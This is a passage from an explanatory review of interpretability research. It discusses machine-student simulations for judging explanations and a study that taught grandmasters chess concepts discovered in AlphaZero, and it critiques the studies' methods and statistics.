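Human studies cost money and can compare only a few explanations. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on theirs. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that an automatic score for explanations agreed with a human measure of explanation quality. Chen and colleagues tried to address this with use-case-grounded simulations (SimEvals), which replace the participants with a machine student.

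A researcher sets up a simulation in three steps:

1. Turn the planned study into a dataset. Each entry contains what a participant would see, such as a person's census record and LIME's feature weights, together with the right answer to the study's question.
2. Train a machine student on these entries. It can learn how to use the explanation without anyone programming a method.
3. Test it on new entries, and repeat the process for each kind of explanation.

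The question can be about something other than the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues also asked whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased, and whether its training data contained an error, such as missing values that someone had filled in with the average. The question about training data has only one answer per model, so the researchers had to train many models, some with the error and some without, to get enough examples.

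Chen and colleagues compared their simulations with published human studies, including Hase and Bansal's, and with a new study of their own. When two explanations led to significantly different accuracy in the machine student, people's accuracy showed a similar significant gap. The simulations therefore worked reasonably well for identifying promising explanations on the three questions tested. They don't predict how accurate people will be, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between machine students may not carry over to people at all.

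A low score is probably more informative than a high one. If a machine student can't answer the question after training on many entries, the explanation may not contain the answer. A high score shows that the information is there, but a person might still be unable to extract it. The simulation leaves out people's biases and the way an explanation looks on the screen. For example, a machine could get a perfect score using an explanation that gave the answer only in the ninth decimal place of a feature weight, even if that explanation was useless to a person.

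The simulation also has to show the machine student the same information that the human study shows people. Chen and colleagues' machine student sees the test case's explanation when it has to guess the model's prediction, but Hase and Bansal withheld that explanation from people in their new-case test. LIME's display includes the model's estimated probability, so some of the machine student's success on this task could come from the explanation leaking the answer.

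### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

The participants in all these studies were learning about models that classify texts, records and photographs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people something that no human knew. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human player. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search program that explores possible continuations.

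The earlier *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that human players lacked. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations, represented by a vector v, and searched for such directions as follows.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, a small gap at which the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. The best move in such a position probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, the search program supplied the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several weaker ones. If z⁺ₜ stands for the network's activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ for those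 after t moves of a weaker one, the program looks for the v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. A vector of zeros would meet these conditions as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. The resulting v represents a simple pattern that is stronger throughout AlphaZero's preferred plan than in the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They then searched for other positions that met the same conditions with the same v, and used these positions, with AlphaZero's best moves, as the teaching examples for that concept.

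Many of the vectors would have been useless, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a student network could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that knew how to play but chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained students either on positions that showed the concept or on random positions from AlphaZero's games, then tested each student on new positions of both kinds. This gave four conditions:

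- trained on the concept and tested on the concept
- trained on the concept and tested on random positions
- trained on random positions and tested on the concept
- trained on random positions and tested on random positions

Training on the concept's positions worked better on both tests. After 50 passes through a small set of them, the student played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. The improvement on random positions suggests that the student had also learned something about chess in general.

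This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Another filter removed 27.1% of the rest because their vectors were no easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to find the best move in 12 to 16 positions, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same positions and tried to solve new positions that showed the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

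| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too low, because results this spread out imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so the improvement is probably real.

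It is less clear that the players learned the concepts. They may have learned from the first set of positions that the answer was usually a quiet, unnatural-looking move, and started to look for such moves everywhere. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already routinely search for unobvious ideas. A control like the one used for the student network could have settled the question, but the study with the players had none. If some grandmasters had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, or had studied one concept and taken a test on another, comparing their gains with those of the other players would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concept itself.

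The study also doesn't show that the players could state what they had learned. The method produces no description of a concept, and the players never saw a label that identified one. They did comment on their thinking. One grandmaster, whose score on a concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, called a move "useful" and the follow-up "not natural", but these comments were about the plan in that position, not what the position had in common with the others.

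Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they say it is not obvious exactly what its positions have in common. A player could therefore learn to choose AlphaZero's move more often without being able to name the feature that makes it best. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its most natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, and only then retreated it to that square. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. In another position, AlphaZero made a modest queen move that prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king.

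### Why people and networks may learn differently

People come to these tests with beliefs that can help or hurt them. In the Bayesian teaching experiment, people expected the network to see what they saw. Strong chess players rely on principles about piece value and king safety, which AlphaZero breaks more readily than they do. AlphaZero also plays for the best possible result, while a human player may choose a move because the opponent is tired or short of time. But someone who sees snow highlighted behind three wolves can guess the classifier's rule at once, because they already know what snow is and can imagine how it might mislead a classifier.

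The gap may be wider for the most advanced concepts a network has learned. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers, so their players may have faced ideas that weren't simple combinations of ones they already had.

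The crowdworkers also saw far fewer examples, 40 reviews compared with at least 1,000 for the networks that ranked attention first. Rankings can change with the number of examples, so part of the disagreement may come from that number rather than from a difference between people and networks. Training networks on 40 reviews could test this. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they took the test, whereas training changes a network's weights directly.

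People and networks need explanations in different forms. A network trained with attention regularisation can learn from highlighted words even if no one can describe what they have in common. A person has to work out the common pattern, so a list of 40 words that matter across all reviews can be more useful than hundreds of highlights. The attention method has no direct way to use such a list.

People and networks can both learn from chess positions paired with their best moves, so the AlphaZero study is promising for comparing the two kinds of student. But the grandmasters studied only concepts that the student network had already learned. To test whether the network's success predicts what people can learn, researchers would also have to teach players some of the concepts that the network failed to learn.
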